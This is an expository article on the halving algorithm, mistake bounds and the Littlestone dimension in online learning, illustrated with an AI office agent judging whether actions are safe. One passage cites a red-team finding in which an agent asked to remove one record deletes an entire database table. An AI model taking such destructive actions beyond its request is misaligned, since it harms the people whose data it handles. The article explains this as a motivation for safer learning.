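# The halving algorithm and mistake bounds when one expert is perfect

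## Predicting with advice: rounds, experts and mistakes

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in the theory of machine learning. A learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions. It hears the opinions of a fixed group of experts before each answer and learns the correct answer afterward. The problem is to make as few mistakes as possible without knowing at the start which experts are reliable. In the simplest case, one expert is never wrong. The best-known method for that case is the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. With N experts, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however long the series is.

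The problem belongs to online learning, in which the learner answers from the first question on, without prior training, and can improve only through the outcomes it sees. The timeline in Abernethy and Shang's *Course Overview and Intro to Online Learning* (2013) begins with Hannan in 1956 and Blackwell in 1957, followed by a "big time gap". The practice of judging a learner by its total number of mistakes comes mainly from Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), which credits Barzdin and Freivald with essentially the same model in 1972.

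### One round

Every round has the same three steps.

1. A question arrives, and each of the N experts answers yes or no.
2. The learner, having heard all of them, gives its own answer.
3. The learner sees the outcome, meaning the correct answer to that question.

The learner makes a mistake when its answer differs from the outcome. T is the number of rounds, and M is the number of mistakes the learner makes in them. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) illustrates this with weather forecasting. You hear the forecasts in the morning and commit to your own, and by evening you know whether it rained. The forecasters in the paper may also give a probability of rain, but the simplest case doesn't need this.

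An expert here is any source of predictions. Blum (2025), in *Online learning*, describes an expert as someone with an opinion, "not necessarily someone who knows anything". Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, use a pool of prediction programs as experts. A hypothesis also qualifies, because it implies an answer to every question. Abernethy and Shang give the example of a league in which an unknown ranking of the teams decides every match, and the learner has to predict the matches. Each possible ranking is an expert, so five teams give 120 experts.

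A more practical example is an AI agent that does office work with eight advisors. Each day someone proposes one action, such as deleting a batch of old customer records, submitting a form to a regulator or sending a payment. Each advisor calls the action safe or unsafe, then the agent makes its own judgment and carries out the action only if it answers "safe". In the evening it learns which answer was right. A larger version has 1,024 advisors, who might be other AI models, automated checks or members of staff.

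The three actions come from *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which points out that an agent with access to such tools can do things nobody can reverse. The evening report is a generous assumption, because an agent that leaves an action alone may never find out whether the action would have been fine. For now, we assume it always finds out.

### No assumption about where the days come from

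In prediction with expert advice, the questions, the advice and the outcomes can come from any source, including one that reacts to the learner. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, mentions spam filtering, where the senders adapt to the filter. A statistician would normally assume that the days resemble one another, so that an advisor who was right 95% of the time last year will be right about 95% of the time this year. Blum points out that without this assumption, past performance no longer predicts future results.

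To prove a mistake bound that holds for any source of questions, advice and outcomes, we can imagine an adversary who knows the learner's method and picks all three as badly as possible for the learner. The adversary doesn't have to exist. If the learner makes at most ten mistakes against it, the learner makes at most ten on every sequence of days, because the adversary could have picked any of those sequences.

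If outcomes are unrestricted, the adversary can make every answer wrong by waiting for the learner to answer and then declaring the opposite correct. Requiring outcomes to follow a fixed rule, so that the same question always has the same answer, doesn't prevent this. Topics in Learning Theory's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* (2026) contains a short proof. It takes any list of T different questions and builds the rule one question at a time, each time choosing the opposite of what the learner would answer given what it has seen so far. No question repeats, so the rule never contradicts itself, and the learner is wrong all T times. The notes also give the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

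A deterministic learner (one that tosses no coins) always gives the same answers to the same history, so an adversary who knows the method can work out all of the answers in advance and write down the whole damaging sequence of outcomes before the first day. The theorem is therefore stronger than the same notes suggest when they attribute the adversary's power to seeing each answer before it fixes the outcome.

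An agent can be right half the time on average by guessing at random, provided the adversary can't see the coin toss. No method can guarantee a better average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the adversary can also choose the outcomes by coin toss, in which case no method does better than guessing. The office agent would then make about 500 wrong decisions in 1,000 days.

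### One perfect expert

So the theory has to assume something, and the simplest useful assumption is that one of the experts is perfect, meaning that it answers correctly in every round. The learner knows that the pool contains a perfect expert but doesn't know which one it is. Such a setting is called "realizable".

Assuming that one advisor is perfect makes a large difference even in a pool of two, where one advisor says "safe" every day and the other says "unsafe" every day. Without that assumption, the adversary can make a deterministic agent wrong on every one of 100 days. With it, every outcome must be the same, so the agent learns which advisor is perfect on the first evening and makes at most one mistake.

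The adversary has more room when the eight advisors are less predictable. It doesn't even have to decide at the start which advisor is perfect, because the outcomes only have to agree with some member of the pool once the game is over, as Li, Wang and Ye (2025) explain in *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Call the advisors who have made no mistake so far the survivors. When all the survivors agree, the agent can copy them and be right, since the perfect advisor is among them. The adversary can therefore force a mistake only on a day when the survivors disagree, and whichever outcome it picks that day, at least one survivor drops out. Since one of the eight must last to the end, there are at most seven such days.

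With eight advisors, one of them perfect, an agent that always follows an advisor who has not yet erred makes at most seven mistakes, however long it runs. If it follows the majority of those advisors instead, it makes at most three. With 1,024 advisors, the limits are 1,023 and ten.

Shalev-Shwartz calls the existence of a perfect expert "a rather strong assumption on the environment". Being sure that a small pool contains one takes a good deal of prior knowledge about the problem, while a huge pool requires very little. If the learner has one expert for every possible string of T outcomes, one of the 2ᵀ experts is certain to be perfect. But the guarantee is then at most log₂ 2ᵀ = T mistakes in T rounds, which is true of any learner. The office agent faces a milder version of this tradeoff, since adding advisors makes it more likely that one of them is perfect but also raises the bound on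 the agent's mistakes.

### Mistake bounds and regret

A mistake bound is a number of mistakes that the learner never exceeds on any allowed sequence, however many rounds it has. Here, a sequence is allowed if at least one expert predicts every round correctly.

A mistake bound doesn't specify when the mistakes happen. Littlestone notes that the adversary could repeat a single question as often as it likes before moving on to ones the learner can't yet answer. The eight advisors could agree for 999 days and split on the thousandth. The agent would have made no mistakes until then, but it would have learned nothing about whom to trust. The theory therefore doesn't establish how much experience an agent needs before it becomes reliable. But, as Blum says, a stretch of days in which the learner learns nothing new does no harm as long as it makes no mistakes during that time.

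If every expert sometimes errs, no fixed bound on the number of mistakes can hold, since the adversary can go on producing bad days for everyone. The usual replacement is regret, the learner's loss minus that of the best expert over the same rounds. When loss simply means mistakes, and the best expert makes k of them, the formula is

regret = M − k.

Suppose that over 1,000 days the best of the eight advisors is wrong 100 times and the agent 130 times. The agent's regret is 30. If instead the best advisor is wrong 400 times and the agent 410 times, the regret is only 10, even though the agent made far more mistakes. Regret measures how well the agent used the advice it had, however bad that advice was, while a mistake bound limits the agent's total number of mistakes. When one expert is perfect, the best expert's mistake count k is zero and the two measures coincide, as Li and colleagues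 note. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) moves from mistake bounds to regret bounds by subtracting the mistakes of the best function in the class.

An adversary can still force high regret on a deterministic agent. Shalev-Shwartz shows this with a result he attributes to Cover, using only the two advisors from before, one who always says "safe" and one who always says "unsafe". The adversary makes the agent wrong on all T days. Exactly one advisor is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half of them. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/2. Low regret is possible if the agent randomizes its predictions with coin tosses that the adversary can't see.

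Regret is "low" here if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. An agent whose regret is the square root of T has made 100 more mistakes than the best expert after 10,000 rounds, and 1,000 more after a million. The excess has fallen from 1% of rounds to 0.1%, but the total has grown tenfold and will keep growing. This growth matters a great deal when one more mistake would be unacceptable, though it hardly matters to someone who cares only about averages.

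### Mentors, queries and irreversible errors

The agent might also have a mentor, a person or trusted policy that it can ask what to do in the present round. In the office, this could be the head of operations. A query is a day on which the agent asks the mentor instead of acting on its own answer. Unlike the advisors, who give their opinions every day unprompted, the mentor has other work to do and answers only when the agent asks.

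Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, require that an agent's performance approach its mentor's and that the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrink towards zero. The mentor may be fallible. Regret in such a setting is the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's, and its definition doesn't involve a best expert.

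A mentor is useful because some mistakes are much worse than others, even though they all add one to M. If the agent calls a safe payment unsafe, a supplier waits another day for the money, but if it calls an unsafe deletion safe, the customer records are gone. The second mistake is an irreversible error, which means no later good decision can repair the harm. Plaut and his co-authors also call this a "catastrophe" and give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

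A catastrophe in this sense can be quite small. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team identified in agents of this kind, in which a user asks the agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the entire database table. In online learning, that counts as one mistake, so an agent with a mistake bound of three could make two more and stay within it. Plaut and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm.

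What is the smallest limit on mistakes that the agent can guarantee for every sequence of days in which one advisor is perfect? Is that limit low enough if any one of those mistakes could be irrecoverable?

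## The halving algorithm and why it errs at most log₂ N times

The halving algorithm keeps a list of the experts that have made no mistakes so far and gives the answer that most of them give. It makes at most log₂ N mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer for every pool of N experts.

### The algorithm and its proof

At the start, the list contains all N experts. Each round then goes as follows.

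1. The learner hears the experts but counts only the answers of those on the list.
2. It gives the answer that more of them gave. In a tie, either answer will do.
3. When it sees the outcome, it crosses off every expert on the list who was wrong.

The proof takes two observations. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the experts on the list gave the same wrong answer, because the learner went with the larger side. So each mistake removes at least half of the survivors, and after M mistakes at most N/2ᴹ are left. The perfect expert is never wrong, so the learner never crosses it off, and at least one survivor always remains. Together these give

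1 ≤ N/2ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N.

Since M is a whole number, we can round the bound down. For 100 experts, log₂ 100 is about 6.6, so the learner makes at most six mistakes.

Zhang (2019), in *Online classification*, arranges the same proof around the logarithm of the number of survivors. This quantity starts at log₂ N, never rises, falls by at least one with every mistake and can't drop below zero. This version is useful because it applies from any day onward. An office agent with 20 of its 1,024 advisors left can make at most four more mistakes, however many it has already made.

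### Eight advisors, three mistakes

In this example, the office agent has eight advisors, A to H, and C is the perfect one, but the agent doesn't know this. If the advisors' votes are tied, the agent answers "unsafe".

| Day | Proposed action | Survivors saying "safe" | Survivors saying "unsafe" | Agent's answer | Outcome | Mistakes so far | Survivors that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
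| 1 | Delete old customer records | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | unsafe | safe | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | Pay an unknown supplier | none | A, B, C, D | unsafe | unsafe | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | Submit a form to a regulator | C, D | A, B | unsafe | safe | 2 | C, D |
| 4 | Pay a regular supplier | C | D | unsafe | safe | 3 | C |
| 5 | Delete duplicate files | C | none | safe | safe | 3 | C |

On day 2, E, F, G and H may all have called the payment safe, but the agent no longer counts them. From day 5 on, it copies C and makes no more mistakes.

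With eight advisors, the agent makes three mistakes only if the survivors split evenly each time it errs and none of them drops out on a day when it is right. If A had called the unknown supplier safe on day 2, the agent would still have answered correctly, but A would have dropped out, and with three survivors the agent could have made only one more mistake.

The rule for ties doesn't change the bound, but it does affect which kind of mistake the agent makes. In all three mistakes in the table, the agent refused a safe action. An agent that answered "safe" in a tie would have the same bound of three, but in an equally unlucky run it would take three unsafe actions.

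### An adversary that forces the full number

The adversary can force the full number of mistakes on any deterministic learner. Each round, it makes the surviving experts split as evenly as possible, looks at the learner's answer and declares the other one correct. The learner is wrong each time, and about half of the survivors remain. With 100 experts, the numbers left after each mistake are 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, which makes six mistakes, exactly the bound. The learner would still be wrong every round if it ignored the experts or used a much cleverer rule than majority voting.

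An adversary can force mistakes even without the power to tell the experts what to say. Littlestone constructs a pool in which the experts follow simple fixed rules and the adversary picks only the questions and the outcomes. For example, suppose advisor 1 calls a payment safe if it is below $1,000, advisor 2 if it is below $2,000, and so on up to advisor 8. The adversary starts with a payment of $4,000, which advisors 5 to 8 call safe and the other four call unsafe. If the agent says "safe", the outcome is "unsafe", and advisors 1 to 4 remain. The adversary then picks a payment of $2,000. If the agent says "unsafe", the outcome is "safe", and advisors 3 and 4 remain. They disagree about a payment of $3,000, so the adversary can use it to force a third mistake. All three outcomes fit a single spending limit, so one advisor has been right throughout. The same construction with 2ⁿ advisors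 forces n mistakes.

So log₂ N, rounded down, is the best possible guarantee for deterministic learners that know only the pool's size. Special rules can do better on some easier pools. A randomized learner can cut the expected number of mistakes to about half, as Brânzei and Peres (2018) explain in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*.

### Following one survivor

The simpler rule of copying one surviving expert until it errs has a much higher limit of N − 1 mistakes, because each mistake may remove only that expert. Schapire and Bradley (2006) derive this limit in *Foundations of Machine Learning* from the fact that each mistake removes at least the copied expert.

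Suppose an office has 1,024 customer accounts, one of which belongs to a fraudster. Each of 1,024 advisors suspects a different account and calls payments to all the others safe.

An agent that copies advisor 1 blocks a payment to account 1 and learns that evening that the account was fine. Only advisor 1 drops out, because all the others had approved the payment. The agent then copies advisor 2 and blocks account 2, and it can make 1,023 mistakes this way. An agent that follows the majority, as halving does, approves almost every payment, because few advisors suspect any given account. It errs when the fraudster's own account comes up, but every advisor except one drops out that evening, so it makes at most one mistake. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, uses a pool like this to show how slow it is to try one hypothesis at a time, and Littlestone uses one to show that halving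 can do much better than log₂ N.

No advisor holds the majority's policy of paying everyone. Angluin's bound of about log₂ N depends on letting the learner propose a rule that isn't in the pool. A learner restricted to rules in the pool can again make N − 1 mistakes.

In this example, though, the single mistake sends money to a fraudster, while the 1,023 mistakes only delay payments to honest customers. An office might well prefer the second agent's record, depending on the size of the payment.

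### Unequal starting weights

The algorithm so far gives every expert one vote. Giving each expert a starting weight instead lets the agent favor experts it may have reason to trust more. It also provides a mistake bound for an infinite pool, where the log₂ N bound doesn't apply.

Give each expert a positive weight, so that all the weights add up to 1. The learner follows the side with the greater total weight among the survivors and crosses off experts exactly as before. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving weight disappears, so after M mistakes at most 1/2ᴹ is left. If the perfect expert started with weight w, that much always remains. Hence w ≤ 1/2ᴹ, or

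M ≤ log₂(1/w).

With equal weights, w is 1/N and the bound is log₂ N again.

Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks prove this bound in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* for questions whose answer can be any whole number, not just yes or no. The learner gives the answer with the most weight. If that answer is wrong, the correct answer had no more weight than the one chosen, and so had at most half of the total.

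Suppose the office agent gives its compliance officer a weight of 1/2 and each of the other seven advisors 1/14. If the compliance officer is perfect, the agent makes at most one mistake, compared with three under equal weights. If one of the others is perfect, the limit is still three, because log₂ 14 rounds down to three. Misplaced trust in a single advisor does little harm because the agent removes that advisor after its first error, however much weight it had.

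Infinite pools matter when the experts are hypotheses, such as all the computer programs that could have produced the outcomes. Infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1, so the weights have to shrink along the list. For example, expert n can have weight 1/(n(n + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If the millionth expert is the perfect one, the learner then makes at most 39 mistakes, while a learner that always copied the first surviving expert on the list could make 999,999.

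Freivalds and colleagues choose weights that fall off more slowly still. Their bound for expert n is log₂ n plus much smaller terms, starting with log₂ log₂ n, and they prove that on some lists no method can avoid such extra terms. A computer can't add up infinitely many weights exactly, so they have it use approximate totals and make them more precise after every mistake, which adds at most one mistake.

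### What the assumption asks

The same expert must be right in every round. It isn't enough for someone in the pool to be right each day. In the earlier pool of two, where one advisor always says "safe" and the other always says "unsafe", one of them is right every day, yet an adversary can make the agent wrong every time. Once each advisor had erred, the halving algorithm's list would be empty and it would have no answer to give. Algorithms for pools without a perfect expert reduce an expert's weight after an error instead of removing the expert.

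The learner must also receive the correct outcomes. One falsely reported outcome is enough to eliminate the perfect expert, and the algorithm never reinstates an expert it has eliminated.

The learner doesn't need a report every evening, however. Littlestone notes that the bound and its proof still hold if the learner updates its list only after its own mistakes. The office agent would only need somebody to object whenever it was wrong. But the objections have to come every time. If the survivors are split five to three and the five are wrong, an agent that hears nothing will keep all eight and give the same wrong answer whenever the question comes up again.

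The assumption requires only one perfect expert. All the others may lie, and they may coordinate their lies with full knowledge of the algorithm. Suppose that 1,023 of the 1,024 advisors conspire. If they all call a dangerous deletion safe, the agent follows them, and that evening it removes all 1,023. They can cause more mistakes if only as many of them lie each time as are needed to mislead the agent. The first mistake removes at least 512 of them, because half of the advisors must be wrong. If they lose as few members as possible, the second removes 256, and the tenth removes the last one. Conspirators who aren't needed for a given lie must tell the truth that day to avoid removal. This is strong protection against bad advisors, although the conspirators choose the day on which they sacrifice their first 512 members.

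The mistake limit also grows slowly with the size of the pool. Doubling the pool adds exactly one to log₂ N, so going from 1,024 advisors to 2,048 raises the limit from ten to eleven. The limit is 19 for a million advisors and 29 for a billion. If the agent isn't sure that its pool contains a perfect advisor, expanding the pool from one thousand candidates to two thousand is worthwhile, at least if one extra mistake is tolerable.

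### No signal after the last mistake

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so an agent that started with eight advisors and has made two mistakes might make its third tomorrow, in ten years or never.

The agent can rule out further mistakes only when the surviving advisors agree on every question that could come up. This is certainly true if only one is left. If several are left, agreement on all the questions so far isn't enough, because two of them might differ only about deletions of more than a million records. The agent can't tell which one to believe until somebody proposes such a deletion, and then it has to answer before it sees the outcome.

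The office agent has no one who can check a complete rule, so it never gets confirmation that its rule is correct. Angluin studies a learner with a teacher who can. The learner submits a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a case that the rule gets wrong. Littlestone shows that any learner with a mistake bound of M can use this teacher to find the correct rule in at most M + 1 attempts. Up to M attempts produce counterexamples, which the learner treats as mistakes, and one more is needed for the teacher to confirm the correct rule.

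Angluin concedes that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers of this kind from a human specialist. She instead tests the rule on randomly drawn cases and accepts it if it passes enough of them. The rule is then probably right about most cases drawn in the same way. But an adversary isn't limited to such cases, and a deletion of a million records could easily be too rare to appear in the test.

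### The cost of a large pool

With a billion experts, the halving algorithm makes at most 29 mistakes, but it still has to consult all of them. In the earlier example of a sports league, with one expert for each possible ranking of the teams, the number of experts grows quickly. Twenty teams give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ experts, for which the algorithm makes at most 61 mistakes. But a computer that checked a billion rankings per second would take 77 years to count the votes for the first match. Angluin calls a direct implementation with an explicit list "infeasible for most domains".

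Sometimes there is a shortcut. Angluin finds one for rules that consist of conditions that must all hold. Imagine a checklist of 30 conditions for a safe payment, of which only some really matter. Each subset of the checklist is a possible rule, so the pool contains 2³⁰ rules, or about a billion. The agent can compute the majority's answer from the checklist alone:

- It starts with all 30 conditions and says "safe" only if the payment meets every one that is still on the list.
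- If it says "unsafe" and turns out to be wrong, it deletes the conditions that the payment failed, since they evidently don't matter.

This agrees with the majority because exactly half of the remaining rules include any given condition, so at least half classify a payment as unsafe if it fails even one condition. The agent deletes at least one condition after each mistake, so it makes at most 30 mistakes, and 30 is also log₂ of the number of rules.

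The agent also never approves an unsafe payment, because the conditions that matter never leave the list. Its only mistakes are refusing safe payments. This result depends on the checklist containing every condition that matters, and few pools are this convenient, but it shows that a learner can sometimes have a mistake bound and also avoid the dangerous kind of mistake.

Podnieks (1977) proves in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that methods that make at most about log₂ n mistakes on every list of functions may need on the order of 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ steps for the m-th prediction, where c is a constant. If c were 1, the fifth prediction would take over four billion steps and the sixth about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

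Limiting computation can increase the number of mistakes. Freivalds and colleagues consider a predictor that may look up only 2ᵐ of the functions' values before its m-th prediction. On some lists, for infinitely many n, it makes at least about 2 log₂ n mistakes when the correct function is in position n. This is roughly twice the bound achievable with unlimited computation.

### Where the algorithm came from

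The algorithm is older than the idea of experts in this field. In *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972) studied how to predict the next value of an unknown function from its earlier values, given a list of computable functions that includes the right one. Podnieks credits them with the log₂ n bound for the n-th function on the list. The proof that Freivalds and colleagues give for this result uses unequal weights, so the weighted version seems to have come before the simpler one that textbooks now teach.

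Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" in the 1970s for the list of survivors, the set of hypotheses that fit everything seen so far. Littlestone also finds a form of the halving idea in Mitchell's 1982 paper. In 1988, Angluin and Littlestone published papers one after the other in the same volume of *Machine Learning*. Angluin described majority voting as a way to find a rule with few attempts and called her result a special case of the one from Riga. Littlestone gave the algorithm its present name and stated the bound as a limit on mistakes. Both also point out that for some pools another method guarantees fewer mistakes than majority voting.

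## The fewest mistakes any learner can guarantee

A learner can improve on log₂ N in two ways. If it knows how its experts make predictions, and not just how many experts there are, it can exploit patterns in their answers. It can also randomize its predictions to make fewer mistakes on average, provided the adversary can't see the random choices.

### Mistake trees

We can draw the adversary's plan as a tree, which Littlestone calls a mistake tree. Each node is a question with two branches, one for each outcome, and each branch leads to another question. The plan obeys the rules if, for every path from the top of the tree down, some expert predicts every outcome along it.

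The eight advisors with spending limits from $1,000 to $8,000 give a tree with three rows. The top question is about a payment of $4,000. The second row has payments of $2,000 and $6,000, and the third has $1,000, $3,000, $5,000 and $7,000. Each of the tree's eight paths fits exactly one advisor.

If every path through the tree contains d questions, the adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes. It asks the top question, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the branch for that outcome, and does the same with each question it reaches. When it gets to the bottom, at least one expert has answered every question correctly.

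The Littlestone dimension of a pool is the largest d for which such a tree exists. The idea dates from 1988, but the name apparently from 2009, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

Any two paths through the tree split at some question and require opposite answers to it, so no expert can fit both. A tree of depth d therefore needs at least 2ᵈ experts, one for each of its 2ᵈ paths, so the dimension is at most log₂ N. It can be far less: for the 1,024 advisors who each suspect a different customer account, log₂ N is 10 but the dimension is 1. Whichever account the adversary asks about, the outcome "unsafe" leaves a single advisor and no further disagreement, so no tree can have two full rows.

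Duplicates don't raise the dimension either, because two experts who always agree can't fill two paths. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five students, one of whom has been caught cheating. There are ten possible rules of the form "if this student cheats, so does that friend". Each hypothesis is a selection of these rules, and the 1,024 hypotheses lead to only ten different sets of cheaters. If the learner gives each set one vote, the halving bound falls from ten mistakes to three. In another example, which uses records of Florentine families, 2⁴⁰ hypotheses lead to only 4,104 different conclusions, and the bound falls from 40 to 12. The learner must work out which conclusions are possible, since it starts with only the list of rules.

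### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than the dimension. Like halving, it keeps a list of survivors and crosses off those who err. It differs only in how it answers:

1. It splits the survivors into those who say "yes" and those who say "no".
2. It works out the Littlestone dimension of each group.
3. It gives the answer of the group with the higher dimension. In a tie, either answer will do.

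The proof resembles the one for halving, with the dimension in place of the number of survivors. Suppose the survivors have dimension d. At least one of the two groups has dimension d − 1 or less, because otherwise we could put the current question on top of their two trees and get a tree of depth d + 1. If the learner is wrong, the group with the lower dimension survives. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and correct answers never raise it. At dimension zero, the survivors agree on every question and the learner makes no more mistakes.

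So a learner can guarantee at most d mistakes on a pool of dimension d, and the adversary's tree shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. This bound is exact for every pool, whereas most results of this kind in learning theory hold only up to a constant factor.

The lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory*, which follow Blum's, describe the optimal rule as differing from halving in which experts it discards after a mistake. A learner that errs discards every expert who agreed with it. Halving predicts with the larger group of experts and discards that group if it is wrong, while the optimal rule does the same with the group that could still cause more mistakes.

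### Seventeen advisors

These two groups aren't always the same. Suppose the office agent has 17 advisors. Nine are fraud specialists, each of whom suspects a different customer account and calls everything else safe. The other eight trust all the accounts but think a proposed deletion of backups is unsafe. Each of these eight also labels three forms for a regulator "safe" or "unsafe" in a different one of the eight possible ways.

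| Proposed action | Nine specialists | Other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | all say "safe" | all say "unsafe" |
| Pay one of the nine suspected accounts | one says "unsafe", eight say "safe" | all say "safe" |
| Submit one of the three forms | all say "safe" | four say "safe", four say "unsafe" |

The adversary first proposes the deletion. Halving follows the nine experts who predict "safe", but the outcome is "unsafe", so those nine are eliminated and eight remain. The adversary then proposes the three forms one at a time. The remaining experts split 4–4, 2–2 and 1–1, and the agent errs each time. That makes four mistakes, the most halving can make with 17 experts.

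The optimal rule answers "unsafe", against the majority, because the eight specialists who say "unsafe" have dimension 3 and the nine who say "safe" have dimension 1. If the deletion turns out to be safe, the agent has made one mistake and can make at most one more. If it is unsafe, the agent has made no mistakes and can make at most three.

The adversary can't force a fourth mistake by starting with a different question. Only one advisor objects to any given account, and only four object to any given form, so the advisors who object to any first question form a group of dimension at most 2. The whole pool therefore has dimension 3.

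Halving does worse here because it counts the nine specialists as nine votes for "safe", although one mistake would be enough to tell all nine apart. In Littlestone's own example, which is about half this size, nine experts split five to four, and halving can make three mistakes while the optimal rule makes at most two.

### What the exact answer costs

The optimal rule requires calculating the dimension of both groups in every round. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, describe this calculation as hard in general, and exact values are known for only a few natural pools. They add the exact value for rules that accept a single range of values, and checked their proof in Lean.

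For example, suppose a payment is safe if it lies between a lower and an upper limit, and there are 100 possible amounts. This gives 5,051 rules, including the one that rejects everything, so the halving bound is 12. The dimension is 11.

An obvious method is to call every payment unsafe until one turns out to be safe, then find the two limits by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. But the adversary can force 12 mistakes on this method. It first makes the 37th amount safe, which the agent wrongly calls unsafe. The lower limit then has 37 possible positions and the upper limit 64, so the adversary can force five more mistakes on the lower limit and six on the upper. Daga and Ramu show that the adversary can force one extra mistake on this method for 50,847 of the pool sizes they consider below 100,000 amounts, and never more than one.

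The optimal method is fast, because its running time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of amounts. But it makes more mistakes on average than the obvious method when the questions come in random order. For an office with no reason to fear an adversary, saving one mistake in the worst case may not be worth making more on average.

### Infinite pools

An infinite pool can have a finite dimension. If there were infinitely many customer accounts, each with an advisor who suspected it, the dimension would still be 1, although log₂ N would be infinite.

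Spending limits, by contrast, have infinite dimension if there is an advisor for every limit between $0 and $1 million, including every fraction of a cent. The adversary asks about $500,000, then about $250,000 or $750,000, and keeps halving the remaining range. It never runs out of limits, so the tree can be arbitrarily deep. The agent can therefore be wrong every day, even though some advisor is perfect. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives a short proof of the infinite dimension along these lines.

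The same pool is easy to learn from random data. The usual measure of difficulty in that setting is the VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which the experts give every possible combination of answers. For spending limits it is only 1, since no limit allows a large payment and forbids a smaller one. An agent that saw randomly chosen payments would soon estimate the limit well. The adversary forces so many mistakes because it can keep choosing payments ever closer to the limit.

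Rounding solves the problem in practice. If limits come in whole cents, there are 100 million possible limits up to $1 million, and the agent makes at most 26 mistakes. A finite dimension is also one of the conditions under which Plaut and colleagues give guarantees for an agent with a mentor.

### Tossing a coin

So far the adversary could work out each of the learner's answers in advance. Now suppose the learner tosses a coin before it answers. The adversary still knows the learner's method and the probabilities, but it has to fix the outcome without seeing how the coin landed. We count the expected number of mistakes, averaged over the learner's coin tosses.

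The simplest such method is to copy a survivor picked at random each day. If k of n survivors are wrong, the learner errs with probability k/n, and those k drop out. The adversary does best by making one survivor wrong at a time. The expected number of mistakes is then

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/2,

which is always less than the natural logarithm ln N. With 1,024 advisors, ln N is 6.9. An agent that copied one survivor by a fixed rule could make 1,023 mistakes, so picking at random helps enormously.

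Brânzei and Peres describe a better method that lies between copying a random survivor and always following the majority. If a share x of the survivors is on the larger side, the learner follows that side with probability 1 + log₄ x. This probability is 1/2 in a tie, 0.79 when three quarters of the survivors agree, and 1 when they all agree.

This rule makes at most log₄ N expected mistakes, which is half of log₂ N. To prove this, we check that the chance of a mistake never exceeds the fall in log₄ of the number of survivors.

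- If the majority is right, a share x survives, and the logarithm falls by −log₄ x. The learner errs if it didn't follow the majority, which also has probability −log₄ x.
- If the minority is right, a share 1 − x survives, and the logarithm falls by −log₄(1 − x). The learner errs with probability 1 + log₄ x, which equals log₄ 4x. This is no greater than the fall as long as 4x(1 − x) ≤ 1, and that holds for every x.

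As in the halving proof, the logarithm can't drop below zero, so adding up all the rounds gives the bound.

When N is a power of two, no learner can guarantee fewer than ½ log₂ N expected mistakes. For log₂ N rounds, the adversary can split the surviving experts evenly between the two predictions and choose the outcome by an independent fair coin toss, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. For other values of N, Brânzei and Peres give the exact optimum as ½(k − 1 + N/2ᵏ), where 2ᵏ is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed N (k here is an exponent, not the best expert's number of mistakes). For 100 experts, the optimum is about 3.3 expected mistakes.

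| Method | Guarantee | With 1,024 experts | Most mistakes in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | log₂ N in every run | 10 | 10 |
| Copy a random survivor | ln N on average | 6.9 | 1,023 |
| Follow a majority of share x with probability 1 + log₄ x | log₄ N on average | 5 | 1,023 |

Randomizing lowers only the average number of mistakes, and it makes the worst run worse. A run of 1,023 mistakes is extremely unlikely, since the agent would have to side with a lone mistaken advisor every day. But smaller excesses over the average are common. If the adversary tosses coins for ten days, as above, any agent makes more than five mistakes in about 38% of runs and makes all ten in one run out of 1,024. An office that needs a firm limit should use a deterministic method.

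### Combining structure and chance

The log₄ N rule uses only the number of experts on each side. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the best randomized guarantee for any given pool. It also uses mistake trees, but the paths may now have different lengths. The adversary starts at the top of a tree and tosses a fair coin for each outcome. Any prediction is then wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner's expected number of mistakes is half the average length of these random paths. The randomized Littlestone dimension is the highest expected number of mistakes that the adversary can force this way, over all mistake trees for the pool.

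Filmus and colleagues prove that a learner can always keep its expected mistakes to this number. In each round, the learner chooses the probability of each answer so that, whatever the outcome, its chance of a mistake plus the randomized dimension of the remaining experts is at most the randomized dimension before the round. For the 17 advisors, this gives about 1.75 expected mistakes. When the deletion comes up first, the agent sides with the eight about 75% of the time, whereas under the log₄ rule it would side with the nine slightly more than half the time.

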